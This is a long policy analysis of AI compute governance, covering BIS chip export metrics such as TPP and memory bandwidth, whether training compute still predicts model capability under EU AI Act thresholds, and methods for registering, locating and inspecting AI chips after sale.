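BIS first put a memory-bandwidth figure for AI chips into its published rules on China in January 2026. Licence applications for China and Macau can get case-by-case review only if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s (Federal Register, 2026). These limits don't determine which chips need a licence.

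A chip must stay below both limits, so a maker can no longer compensate for fast memory by cutting arithmetic speed, as it could with the H20 under the 2023 thresholds. The B200 and Ironwood exceed both limits, while the H200 is well below them. BIS also names AMD's MI325X as eligible. By AMD's specifications, that chip scores about 20,900 TPP and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The TPP limit is less than 1% above that score, so it looks as if officials set it to include chips they had already decided to allow, rather than by estimating where danger begins.

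The definition of memory bandwidth covers DRAM both inside and outside the chip's package. If a chip reaches some of its memory through a link that also connects it to other chips, that traffic must count as either memory or interconnect bandwidth. A designer therefore can't keep memory out of the calculation by moving it to another circuit board.

Applicants must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the amount of memory in its package and its peak power consumption, though the rule sets no limits on these. They must explain any changes in a model's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory then tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips do not exceed the specifications in the application. These tests provide much stronger evidence than the usual basis for TPP, the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure.

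The rule also makes it harder to design a chip to fit the new limits. BIS describes the policy as covering chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, and the rule caps China's total at half of what American users have received. A chip made only for China would therefore have no allowance, because it would have no American sales.

### When FLOP and TPP disagree

Training thresholds count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, while TPP gives the 8-bit operation half the weight. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at 16 bits and 2.8 × 10^18 at 8 bits, but its TPP is 15,832 at either precision.

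A developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 can therefore reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 3.5 million H100-hours instead of 7 million. The switch brings more of a given cluster's output under the threshold, but it also allows more training on a cluster that stays within an export limit. The 757 H100s that fit within BIS's limit for remote access would need 386 days to perform 10^25 FLOP at 16 bits and 193 days at 8 bits. These figures hold if utilisation stays the same and all the work moves to 8 bits. In practice, developers keep some calculations at higher precision, so they gain less than a factor of two.

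Which unit is better depends on how much a model learns from a less precise operation. If an 8-bit operation is nearly as useful as a 16-bit one, TPP misses most of the benefit of switching. DeepSeek's tests suggest that it is, since training mostly at 8 bits raised the model's error by less than 0.25% compared with training at 16 bits. But this can't be true at every lower precision. Cadence points out that one 16-bit multiply-accumulate is not at all the same as eight 2-bit ones, although they would add the same amount to a chip's TPP. Counting FLOP would be even less accurate, because it would treat the eight as eight times as much work.

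The difference will matter more as low-precision training spreads. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, each took about three years to reach half of the models it studied. It projected that 8-bit training could become standard by around 2028, and that 4-bit training might follow if developers can keep it stable. Epoch AI could identify the format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and many leading developers no longer publish it. The most compute-intensive models tend to adopt new formats early, so frontier models may already be further along in this shift than these data suggest.

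TPP can also make chips look more alike than they are. Huawei's 910C has 81% of the TPP of an H100, but it lacks the 8-bit floating-point format that developers use for training, which Huawei plans to add in its next generation. A developer who trains at 8 bits on H100s and at 16 bits on 910Cs would get only about 40% as many operations per second from each 910C as from each H100.

Nvidia's B300 shows the opposite problem. It has the same 8-bit and 16-bit speeds as the B200 but is 50% faster at 4 bits, performing 13,500 trillion operations per second. Since the highest score counts, its TPP is 54,000, compared with 36,000 for the B200. A company limited to 12 million TPP could use 333 B200s or 222 B300s. If it trained at 8 bits, it would have a third less computing speed with the B300s.

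BIS could avoid this by rating chips only at precisions that developers use for large training runs. It would then have to decide when 4-bit training had become practical, and would probably decide too late. Using each chip's highest score avoids that judgement but overrates some chips.

### What a peak speed leaves out

TPP rates a chip as if it never waited for data and ran perfect software. Real chips perform well below that rating. In late 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested AMD's MI300X against Nvidia's H100. The AMD chip's rated speed at 16 bits was about 32% higher, but in the tests it performed roughly 620 trillion operations per second and the H100 roughly 720, mostly because Nvidia's software was better. Better software can reverse such a result without any change to the hardware.

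Utilisation can matter as much as the number of chips. *Measuring NPU Performance*, the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's guide to AI processors for small devices, notes that a processor running at 90% utilisation can do the work of two similar ones running at 45%. But if a regulator adjusted a chip's score for utilisation, the score would partly reflect the skill of the customer's engineers. An export control also has to allow for improvements the customer makes after delivery, which is a good reason to rate chips by their theoretical maximum performance.

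Per-chip scores don't measure how well chips work together, either. A B200 scores almost three times as high as a 910C. But Nvidia's largest standard rack connects 72 Blackwell chips at full speed, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 910Cs. By the scores in the table, the Huawei system totals 4.9 million TPP and 72 B200s total 2.6 million. The Huawei system makes up for weaker chips by using more of them, so it consumes far more electricity.

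BIS's November 2026 rule adds up the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips in a data centre or several linked ones (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The sum is simple to calculate and gives an upper limit on arithmetic speed. But 700 H100s on a single fast network have the same total TPP as 700 split among seven separate rooms, although only the first group could easily train one large model.

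Unusual designs are the hardest to fit on the scale. Cerebras makes its WSE-3 processor from an entire silicon wafer, about 57 times the area of an H100's die, and advertises a speed of 125 petaflops. If all of that were dense 16-bit arithmetic, the processor would score 2 million TPP, as much as 126 H100s. But Cerebras designed it to skip multiplications by zero, so the dense speed that BIS would use is probably much lower. The processor has 44 GB of memory on the wafer, about half as much as an H100 has, but can read it thousands of times faster.

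The January 2026 limit on memory bandwidth covers only DRAM, so a chip could pass the test with extremely fast SRAM, a type of memory that sits on the processor itself. The first inference chip from the American company Groq scores 6,000 TPP and reads its SRAM at 80,000 GB/s, 12 times the limit, but its DRAM bandwidth is zero because it has no DRAM. The chip's small memory makes this gap less serious. Each one holds only 0.23 GB, so a 70 GB model would need more than 300 of them. Still, a rule that limits memory bandwidth in order to limit inference should probably cover every kind of memory.

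### Other ways to compare chips

H100-equivalents are easier to picture than TPP, but they have most of the same weaknesses. Epoch AI calculates them from 8-bit speed, so a B300 counts as about 2.3 H100s, whereas dividing the B300's TPP by the H100's gives 3.4. The choice of method makes little difference for older chips, and either is good enough for tracking the growth of a company's or country's stock. Both are less suitable for setting a strict limit on what people may own. If only arithmetic speed counted, someone could keep 106 H20s within MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents and run large models on them, which is a good reason for MIRI's draft treaty to limit memory too.

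Benchmarks measure how chips perform in practice. MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how long systems take to train particular models to a fixed quality and how quickly they run trained models. The results reflect memory, networking and software, so they are more useful than TPP to a buyer choosing between systems. They could also help officials judge whether a foreign chip is a real substitute for an American one.

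Benchmarks would work badly as a legal limit. Chipmakers normally tune their software to score as high as possible and win customers, but a company that wants an export licence would prefer a low score. It could submit the chip with slow software, get it approved and let the customer install something better. Officials would also have to choose new test models as AI changed, and a chip might do well on one model and badly on another. Peak speed is a cruder measure, but a company cannot lower it by submitting poor software.

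Electricity is the easiest measure to check from outside a data centre, but the worst for comparing chips of different types. An A100 or an H20 draws up to 400 watts and a B200 up to 1,000. Leaving aside cooling and other equipment, ten megawatts could supply 25,000 H20s with a total of 59 million TPP, 25,000 A100s with 125 million, or 10,000 B200s with 360 million. An inspector who knew only the power supply could therefore misjudge a site's total TPP by a factor of six. Power is still good enough for finding large sites and for setting an upper limit on their TPP, which an inspector can calculate by assuming that every chip is of the most efficient type available. The January rule's requirement to report peak power could help, because officials could compare a data centre's electricity use with what its declared chips would draw.

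A foundry knows what it is manufacturing, but not always what speed the designer will claim for the finished chip. In January 2025 BIS began to presume that certain advanced chips exceeded its limits unless the companies involved could show otherwise. One accepted way was to count the transistors, with 30 billion as the basic limit (an H100 has 80 billion). A transistor count is a poor guide to what a chip is for, but a packaging company can estimate it from the die's area and manufacturing process without trusting the designer. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

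Tests with several parts, such as the one in the January rule, are the most promising for deciding which chips to export, because training and inference need different hardware. A limit on arithmetic speed for training and another on memory bandwidth for inference would together cover most of the chips in the table reasonably well. But each additional limit makes the rule harder to apply and gives designers another boundary to work around. Any fixed set of limits will also become outdated. Buyers once compared processors by megahertz, which VentureBeat notes has become less relevant to a computer's overall performance. TPP could also become less relevant if future chips gain more from memory or networking than from faster arithmetic.

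## Whether training compute still indicates what a model can do

An accurate count of FLOP helps a regulator only if models trained with more compute are generally more capable. That assumption was fairly safe when lawmakers chose their thresholds. It is less safe now, because developers get more capability from a given amount of compute every year and have found ways to improve a model without a bigger main training run. Supporters and critics of the thresholds agree on this, but disagree about whether compute still predicts capability well enough to serve as a first filter.

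### What scaling laws predict

For a language model, loss is the average error in predicting the next token. A common form of scaling law is:

loss = E + a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute, and E is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used. Researchers estimate a and b from models they have already trained. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the part of the error above E by about 11%.

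Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can improve at predicting football reports and tax forms without improving at chemistry. According to Erben and colleagues, compute predicts loss well but correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks, though enough to forecast scores on existing benchmarks (standard tests). It is an unreliable predictor of performance on a single task, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

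Smooth progress can also look sudden because, as Heim and Koessler explain, people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as getting exactly the right answer. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about 12% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish about 82% of the time. A regulator who looked only at the final result would see the model go from usually failing to usually succeeding.

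Specialised training can make compute a poor guide to a model's score on a particular test. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Erben and colleagues cite work in which further training on synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using only about 2% as much compute as its original training. Even a model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. But small models like these seem unable to reason across different subjects, so they are stronger evidence against using compute to predict one skill than against using it to identify broadly capable models.

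### How quickly compute requirements fall

Estimates of how quickly better algorithms and data reduce compute requirements differ widely, partly because researchers measure different things.

In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, based on how the loss of 231 language models varied with their training compute and publication date. In December 2025, Ho and a different group of colleagues put scores from many benchmarks on a common scale and estimated a yearly fall of about sixfold, with a range from one (no progress) to 50. The same month, MIRI's Technical Governance Team estimated the rate of catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to match an ability falls once a leading model has shown it. They put it at between 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

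If a capability first needs 10^25 FLOP and the requirement falls r-fold a year, it will need 10^24 after log(10) / log(r) years:

| Yearly fall in required compute | Time from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | Time from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The estimates may be compatible. Loss leaves out much of what developers gain from later training, while benchmark scores include it, along with any gains from preparing for the tests. Catch-up should be faster still, because followers know what is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. The catch-up rate is the most relevant of the three for a regulator who wants to know how soon a dangerous ability will appear in models below the threshold. It is also the newest, and it depends on rough estimates of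 training compute, which developers mostly don't publish.

### Reasoning training and longer answers

Epoch AI published *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* jointly with writers from Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the subject because the thresholds cover its models. The post says that when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of total training compute, so a bigger total usually meant a larger model trained on more data. Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning and worked examples to teach a model to solve problems in many steps, has changed this. For now, it improves the model far more per operation than further pre-training would.

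Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably made by training GPT-4o further. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on the hardest level of a mathematics test rose from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training, although OpenAI has not confirmed that figure or that o1 was built on GPT-4o. o1 also works for longer before answering, so the gains can't be attributed to the extra training alone. DeepSeek's R1-Zero offers a cleaner comparison because the scores come from the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Its score on a competition mathematics test rose from 10% to 71% after 8,000 training steps, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

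These gains make a model's total training compute a poor guide to its ability, because one FLOP of reasoning training can improve a model as much as many FLOP of pre-training. But reasoning training may not keep using so little compute. Epoch AI found that the compute used for it was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training used a tenth as much compute as pre-training, a single tenfold increase would make the two equal. Growth that fast can't last long, since developers would run out of chips, but it could make reasoning training the larger part of the total. A rule that counts all training compute, as the EU's does, would then still cover the largest efforts, while one that counts only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, would miss most of them.

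Compute spent on answering is harder to include in the count. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 5% of attempts. If the user runs it 50 times and has a test that recognises a correct program, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The user pays for 50 answers instead of one, but the training compute doesn't change. Repeated attempts work well where answers are easy to check, as with code or formal proofs, and much less well where a wrong answer looks as convincing as a right one. The expense also puts some limit on the danger, because an ability that takes thousands of attempts is available only to people who can pay for them.

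Tools have a similar effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gives a Claude model access to files, databases and other software. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 scores much higher with tools than without. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* called the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Training compute does not determine capability, but the case for using it as a first filter still holds, as the paper accepts.

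### Students, teachers and reward models

Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability, since the compute counted for a student model leaves out what was used to train its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. At the same ratio, the student of a teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would need only 1.5 × 10^24, far below the EU's threshold, though the ratio probably doesn't hold at that scale. BERT did much simpler tasks than current models, and a student that nearly matches its teacher on familiar tests may fall behind on new ones. Still, distillation is now common at the leading companies, since small models are cheaper to run. Meta used a much larger model, Behemoth, to help train its smaller Llama 4 models.

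Generating synthetic data can also take a large share of the compute. It accounted for about a quarter of the pre-training compute for Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case. Developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used models to write whole practice environments, including the tasks, tools and rules for marking the results. It is not obvious how the EU's rules treat compute used to build such environments or to sort and grade existing text.

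The Commission does not count the compute used to train reward models, although these models can determine how much a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers partly credited better reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Adding all these items to the total would make it larger but not necessarily more informative, because nobody has good measurements of how much a FLOP of each kind contributes or how the kinds interact. Reasoning training, for instance, works poorly on a weak pre-trained model. Epoch AI therefore doubts that changing the number in the law would be enough. Officials could update the number regularly to correct for algorithmic progress in pre-training if that were the only problem.

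One proposed correction is "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by a factor that accounts for better methods. A model has four times the effective compute of GPT-4 if a developer using GPT-4's methods would have needed four times GPT-4's compute to match it. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute yet, because it requires choosing a performance test, it can't be known before training, and checking it could expose a company's trade secrets.

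### Whether the largest runs still produce the best models

Defenders reply that new techniques raise every developer's results, so the developers with the most compute stay ahead. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can match a five- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They suggest setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. But they don't expect such techniques to let a small model overtake one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some work better on large models. Despite its criticisms, Epoch AI also expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing where companies spend the most compute.

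Epoch AI found some evidence that benchmark scores track training compute while compiling a list of models above 10^25 FLOP. It set aside models whose training compute was known and estimated that compute from their benchmark scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, for models whose true compute ranged from 7.2 × 10^23 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is accurate enough to place most models within an order of magnitude of their true compute.

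Estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores are not accurate enough to apply a legal threshold. Llama-3-70B was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 2 × 10^25. Qwen-2.5-72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and its estimate was 1.5 × 10^25. An official relying on scores would have wrongly placed both models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The test also favours those who defend compute as an indicator of capability, because Epoch AI included only models from 2024 and excluded older, less efficient ones. It did not try the method on reasoning models, whose scores may bear a different relation to training compute.

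The leading models since then are harder to use as evidence. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI inferred the figures for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from benchmark scores. Using those figures to show that compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular. Estimates based on performance can also differ from what developers report. Inflection reported training Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI listed the model at 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model known to have used that much.

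GPT-5 is the best-known exception to the rule that bigger training runs make better models. Epoch AI has concluded that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. This reverses the expected order within one company, where differences in data and staff should matter least. GPT-5 would still have exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP unless it used less than about a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute, which Epoch AI roughly estimates at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. On the same estimate, neither model would have reached the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, although an error of the usual size could put GPT-4.5 above it.

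Published figures are barely enough to test the defenders' claim on the models of 2026. Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025, and developers who reported their compute in 2026, such as EngGPT2's, work far below the frontier. The claim is plausible because the companies with the best models also own or rent the most chips. But a company's chip supply doesn't show how much compute went into training a particular model, because the company can use its chips for experiments, teacher models and synthetic data instead of one enormous training run.

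A filter can still be useful even if it catches a capability only when it first appears. If a dangerous ability first emerges in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, then at the rates in the table, someone will be able to reproduce it with 10^25 between seven months and two years later. Officials with a threshold at 10^25 would have that long to examine the ability and prepare defences before it reached models they don't automatically see. This is a decent warning period at the slower rates, but at 60-fold a year it is hardly longer than some training runs.

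### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it thinks developers trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it could not rule out. It counts all variants of a model as one. Only nine of the 33 estimates are in its most precise category, and eight models have no numerical estimate. These figures are from mid-2025, so the number must be higher now. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

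Forecasters disagree about how fast the number of models above training-compute thresholds is growing. Erben and colleagues projected the total for three dates up to August 2026, and their error margins ran from 25 models to 2,007. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is more precise, giving 90% intervals of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects the number above 10^26 to pass 200 by 2030, up from a few in 2025, and warns that this threshold too could become hard to operate.

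Erben and colleagues think regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the present one catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In Epoch AI's list, only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above that. The new threshold would therefore have caught too few models in mid-2025 to meet their target. By the end of 2028 it would probably catch more than 20 and need raising again.

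They expect this, and propose reviews twice a year that consider how many models the threshold covers, what those models can do and how far algorithms have improved. Because the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold meant to last six months should allow for roughly a doubling. They would prefer a permanent expert body to watch the field between reviews. Officials could also publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, so that a rule change would not surprise a company halfway through a run of several months.

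### Which way a threshold should move

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while bigger training runs, limited staff and growing experience with models that turn out to be safe are reasons to raise it. The table shows each option over three years, starting at 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act.

| Threshold | Level in December 2026 | Aim it serves |
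|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^25 | Giving developers a stable rule for models of a given size |
| Falling threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^23 | Covering every model with a given level of ability |
| Rising four- to fivefold a year | 6.4 × 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^27 | Examining the newest models with a limited staff |
| One-tenth of the largest known run | Depends on that run | Following the frontier without waiting for officials |

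The falling and rising thresholds are now at least 1,700 times apart, so deciding what the rule is for matters far more than measuring compute to within 30%.

Lowering the threshold over time makes sense for a regulator worried about a specific ability, such as designing pathogens, that stays dangerous however cheaply someone can produce it. But a falling threshold soon covers small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million, so a run at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would cost about $260,000 even if chips got no cheaper. The threshold need not fall as fast as algorithms improve, though, because a society with better defences can tolerate abilities that used to be alarming. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort and use other rules for capabilities that have spread.

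A rising threshold keeps the caseload manageable and lets officials see what is coming next, but models drop out of scope without becoming any safer. Erben and colleagues justify raising the threshold partly by arguing that training compute is growing faster than algorithms are improving, though they admit that the measurements are poor. Their argument holds if algorithms improve threefold a year but not if they improve sixfold, and it fails badly if the catch-up estimates are right. They also say that faster algorithmic progress could force the threshold down, and that regulators might then have to add a cut-off date to avoid covering old models.

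Tying the threshold to the largest known run would avoid frequent legislation, but one company could then exempt nearly all its competitors' models, and its own older ones, by announcing a run ten times larger than any before. With Grok-3 as the reference in mid-2025, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Gemini 1.0 Ultra from 2023 would have stayed in scope at 5 × 10^25, while the much more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have dropped out at 3.4 × 10^25, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Developers would also have trouble planning, as they would under Hooker's yearly ranking.

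A fixed threshold has none of these complications. It works well for light duties such as notification, which officials can extend to hundreds of models without much extra work, but much less well for detailed evaluations.

### What the Commission has done

The AI Act gives grounds for either raising or lowering its compute threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler read as a moving frontier and therefore a reason to raise the threshold. But the Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary in light of algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it, and "increased hardware efficiency". More efficient hardware lets more developers afford a given amount of compute, but it doesn't change what a FLOP can achieve.

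The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2, from France's best-known AI developer, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude both.

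The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note. In April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. July's amendments to the Act delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems but left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

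In the meantime, a provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the provider bears the burden of proof, and officials will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its capabilities. A model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have a better chance than one at 4.6 × 10^26. This lets the Commission excuse weak models one at a time, but each request takes up staff time that could be spent examining stronger ones.

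## Whether chips can be located and followed after they are sold

Export licences and compute caps both depend on being able to find a chip months or years after it leaves the factory. Nobody currently keeps a complete record of where chips go. A manufacturer knows its first customer and a data-centre operator knows which chips are in its own building, but governments usually have to ask about everything in between.

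Tracking a chip means establishing its identity, location and use, and a method that establishes one often does not establish the others. Ansari rated the main methods on a four-step scale. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no fundamental research, while those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype.

| Method | What it shows | Ansari's rating | Examples of proponents |
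|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of serial numbers, owners and transfers | Who should have each chip, and where | Near-term | Scher and colleagues; Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Location check by signal delay | Roughly where a working chip is | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D | Sponsors of the Chip Security Act |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in a building on one day | Deployable now | Scher and colleagues |
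| Operation counter on the chip | How much computing the chip has done | Requires R&D | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Expiring licence on the chip | Nothing by itself, but it makes the owner seek renewal | Requires R&D to withstand a hostile state | Researchers at RAND |

### A register of chips

A chip registry would start at the factory, where the manufacturer would record a unique number for each chip. Sellers and buyers would report every transfer, the data centre would confirm that the chip had arrived, and the last owner would report its destruction. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. Few factories would have to take part. In 2023, fewer than two dozen could make chips below 14 nanometres, according to Ansari.

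A registry contains only what owners declare, but it gives inspectors something to check. If the registry lists 5,000 chips at a site in Malaysia and inspectors find 4,200, the owner has to explain the other 800. Each chip's identity should be built into the silicon, because anyone can copy a printed serial number. Nvidia already fuses secret keys into each H100 during manufacture, and the chip can use them to prove its identity.

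Millions of advanced chips are already in use, and a new registry would include them only if their owners came forward. This gap would shrink as the chips aged. *Part II* of a study of hardware guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. A registry of new chips that started now could therefore cover most of the hardware that matters at the frontier by about 2030. It would help less against someone reproducing an older capability with fewer or older chips.

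### Location from signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to reply to a message limits how far away it can be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how this would work. A trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange:

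maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server's message within five milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip could be in Singapore but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away and would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel faster than light.

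Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the shortest route, so a chip looks farther away than it is, even when its owner is honest. Measuring from several servers in different directions narrows the area where the chip could be. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not to identify its building or to tell whether it is in Singapore or a Malaysian data centre just across the strait.

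Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari cites, estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough and that setting up and running the system for several years would cost less than $1 million. The H100 already has a protected area that could run the check. But the method fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key, and it can't locate a chip that is switched off or disconnected from outside networks. A chip that stopped replying might be smuggled, broken or in a secure facility with no internet connection, and officials would have to decide what to do about it.

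Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show who is using it. A company in Beijing could rent a chip in Malaysia that passes every location check, so BIS would still need the customer checks in its November rule.

### Inspections

Inspectors can count and identify chips without new technology. BIS already carries out "end-use checks" at foreign companies, and treaty proposals include surprise inspections. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention, a precedent for such inspections, lets inspectors interview a facility's staff as well as examine its equipment.

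Inspections take a lot of labour, but a registry reduces it by letting inspectors check a random sample. If 5% of the listed chips are missing, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). If 1% are missing, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance. Sampling is therefore a good way to find large diversions, but it will usually miss the theft of a few chips. If ten of 10,000 were missing, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them only about 6% of the time.

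An inspection also shows only where the chips are that day. The owner could move them the following week, so inspectors would have to return or combine their visits with location checks.

### Counters and licences on the chip

Enforcing a cap on training requires evidence of how much computing the chips have done. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and communication, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults. Software can access the counters through the chip's firmware, the low-level code that controls the hardware. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest option, but also the weakest against a dishonest owner.

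Petrie and Aarne propose adding a separate "guarantee processor" that checks the AI chip's work against agreed rules. It could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the developer's code or data. If someone tampered with the secure enclosure around it, the enclosure would either show evidence of this or permanently disable the AI chip. Building the processor into the chip would be most secure, but would take years and could not help with chips already sold. Adding it to existing servers would be quicker. Changing only the firmware or software would be quicker still, but would rely on the limited protection those machines already have.

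Another design would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which would stop working unless an authority renewed its licence. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. RAND researchers describe a milder version, in which a chip would run at 1% of its normal performance once its licence expired.

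Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counters would take leading chip companies 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If development began in December 2026, the counters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne similarly estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ordinary ones in frontier development, from the time a manufacturer begins serious work.

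That is a long delay for a treaty. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would by then be 420 to 6,600 times lower, and many more people could train a dangerous model on hardware without counters.

The other tools that Ansari thinks a treaty would need most, including hardware off-switches and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are at the same early stage. The methods that work today, such as cloud billing records and export licensing, mostly suit a government regulating companies under its own law. Ansari suggests treaty hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but doing this to thousands would be extremely expensive. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture is a greater danger, because it could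 affect every chip.

### What outsiders can see now

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They call these units chips, but the total matches the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI reports, so the number of physical chips is probably different. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and about 3.4 million to other owners, some small known companies and some unknown.

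Knowing who owns a chip is much easier than knowing where it is. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that hold about 15% of the total, or roughly three million H100-equivalents. It looked only for large sites, so a government that searched harder would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the unattributed stock, leaving around a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that size could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 42 minutes at 40% utilisation, so even a small part of it would matter to a treaty.

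Analysts find large data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about ten megawatts and usually has cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

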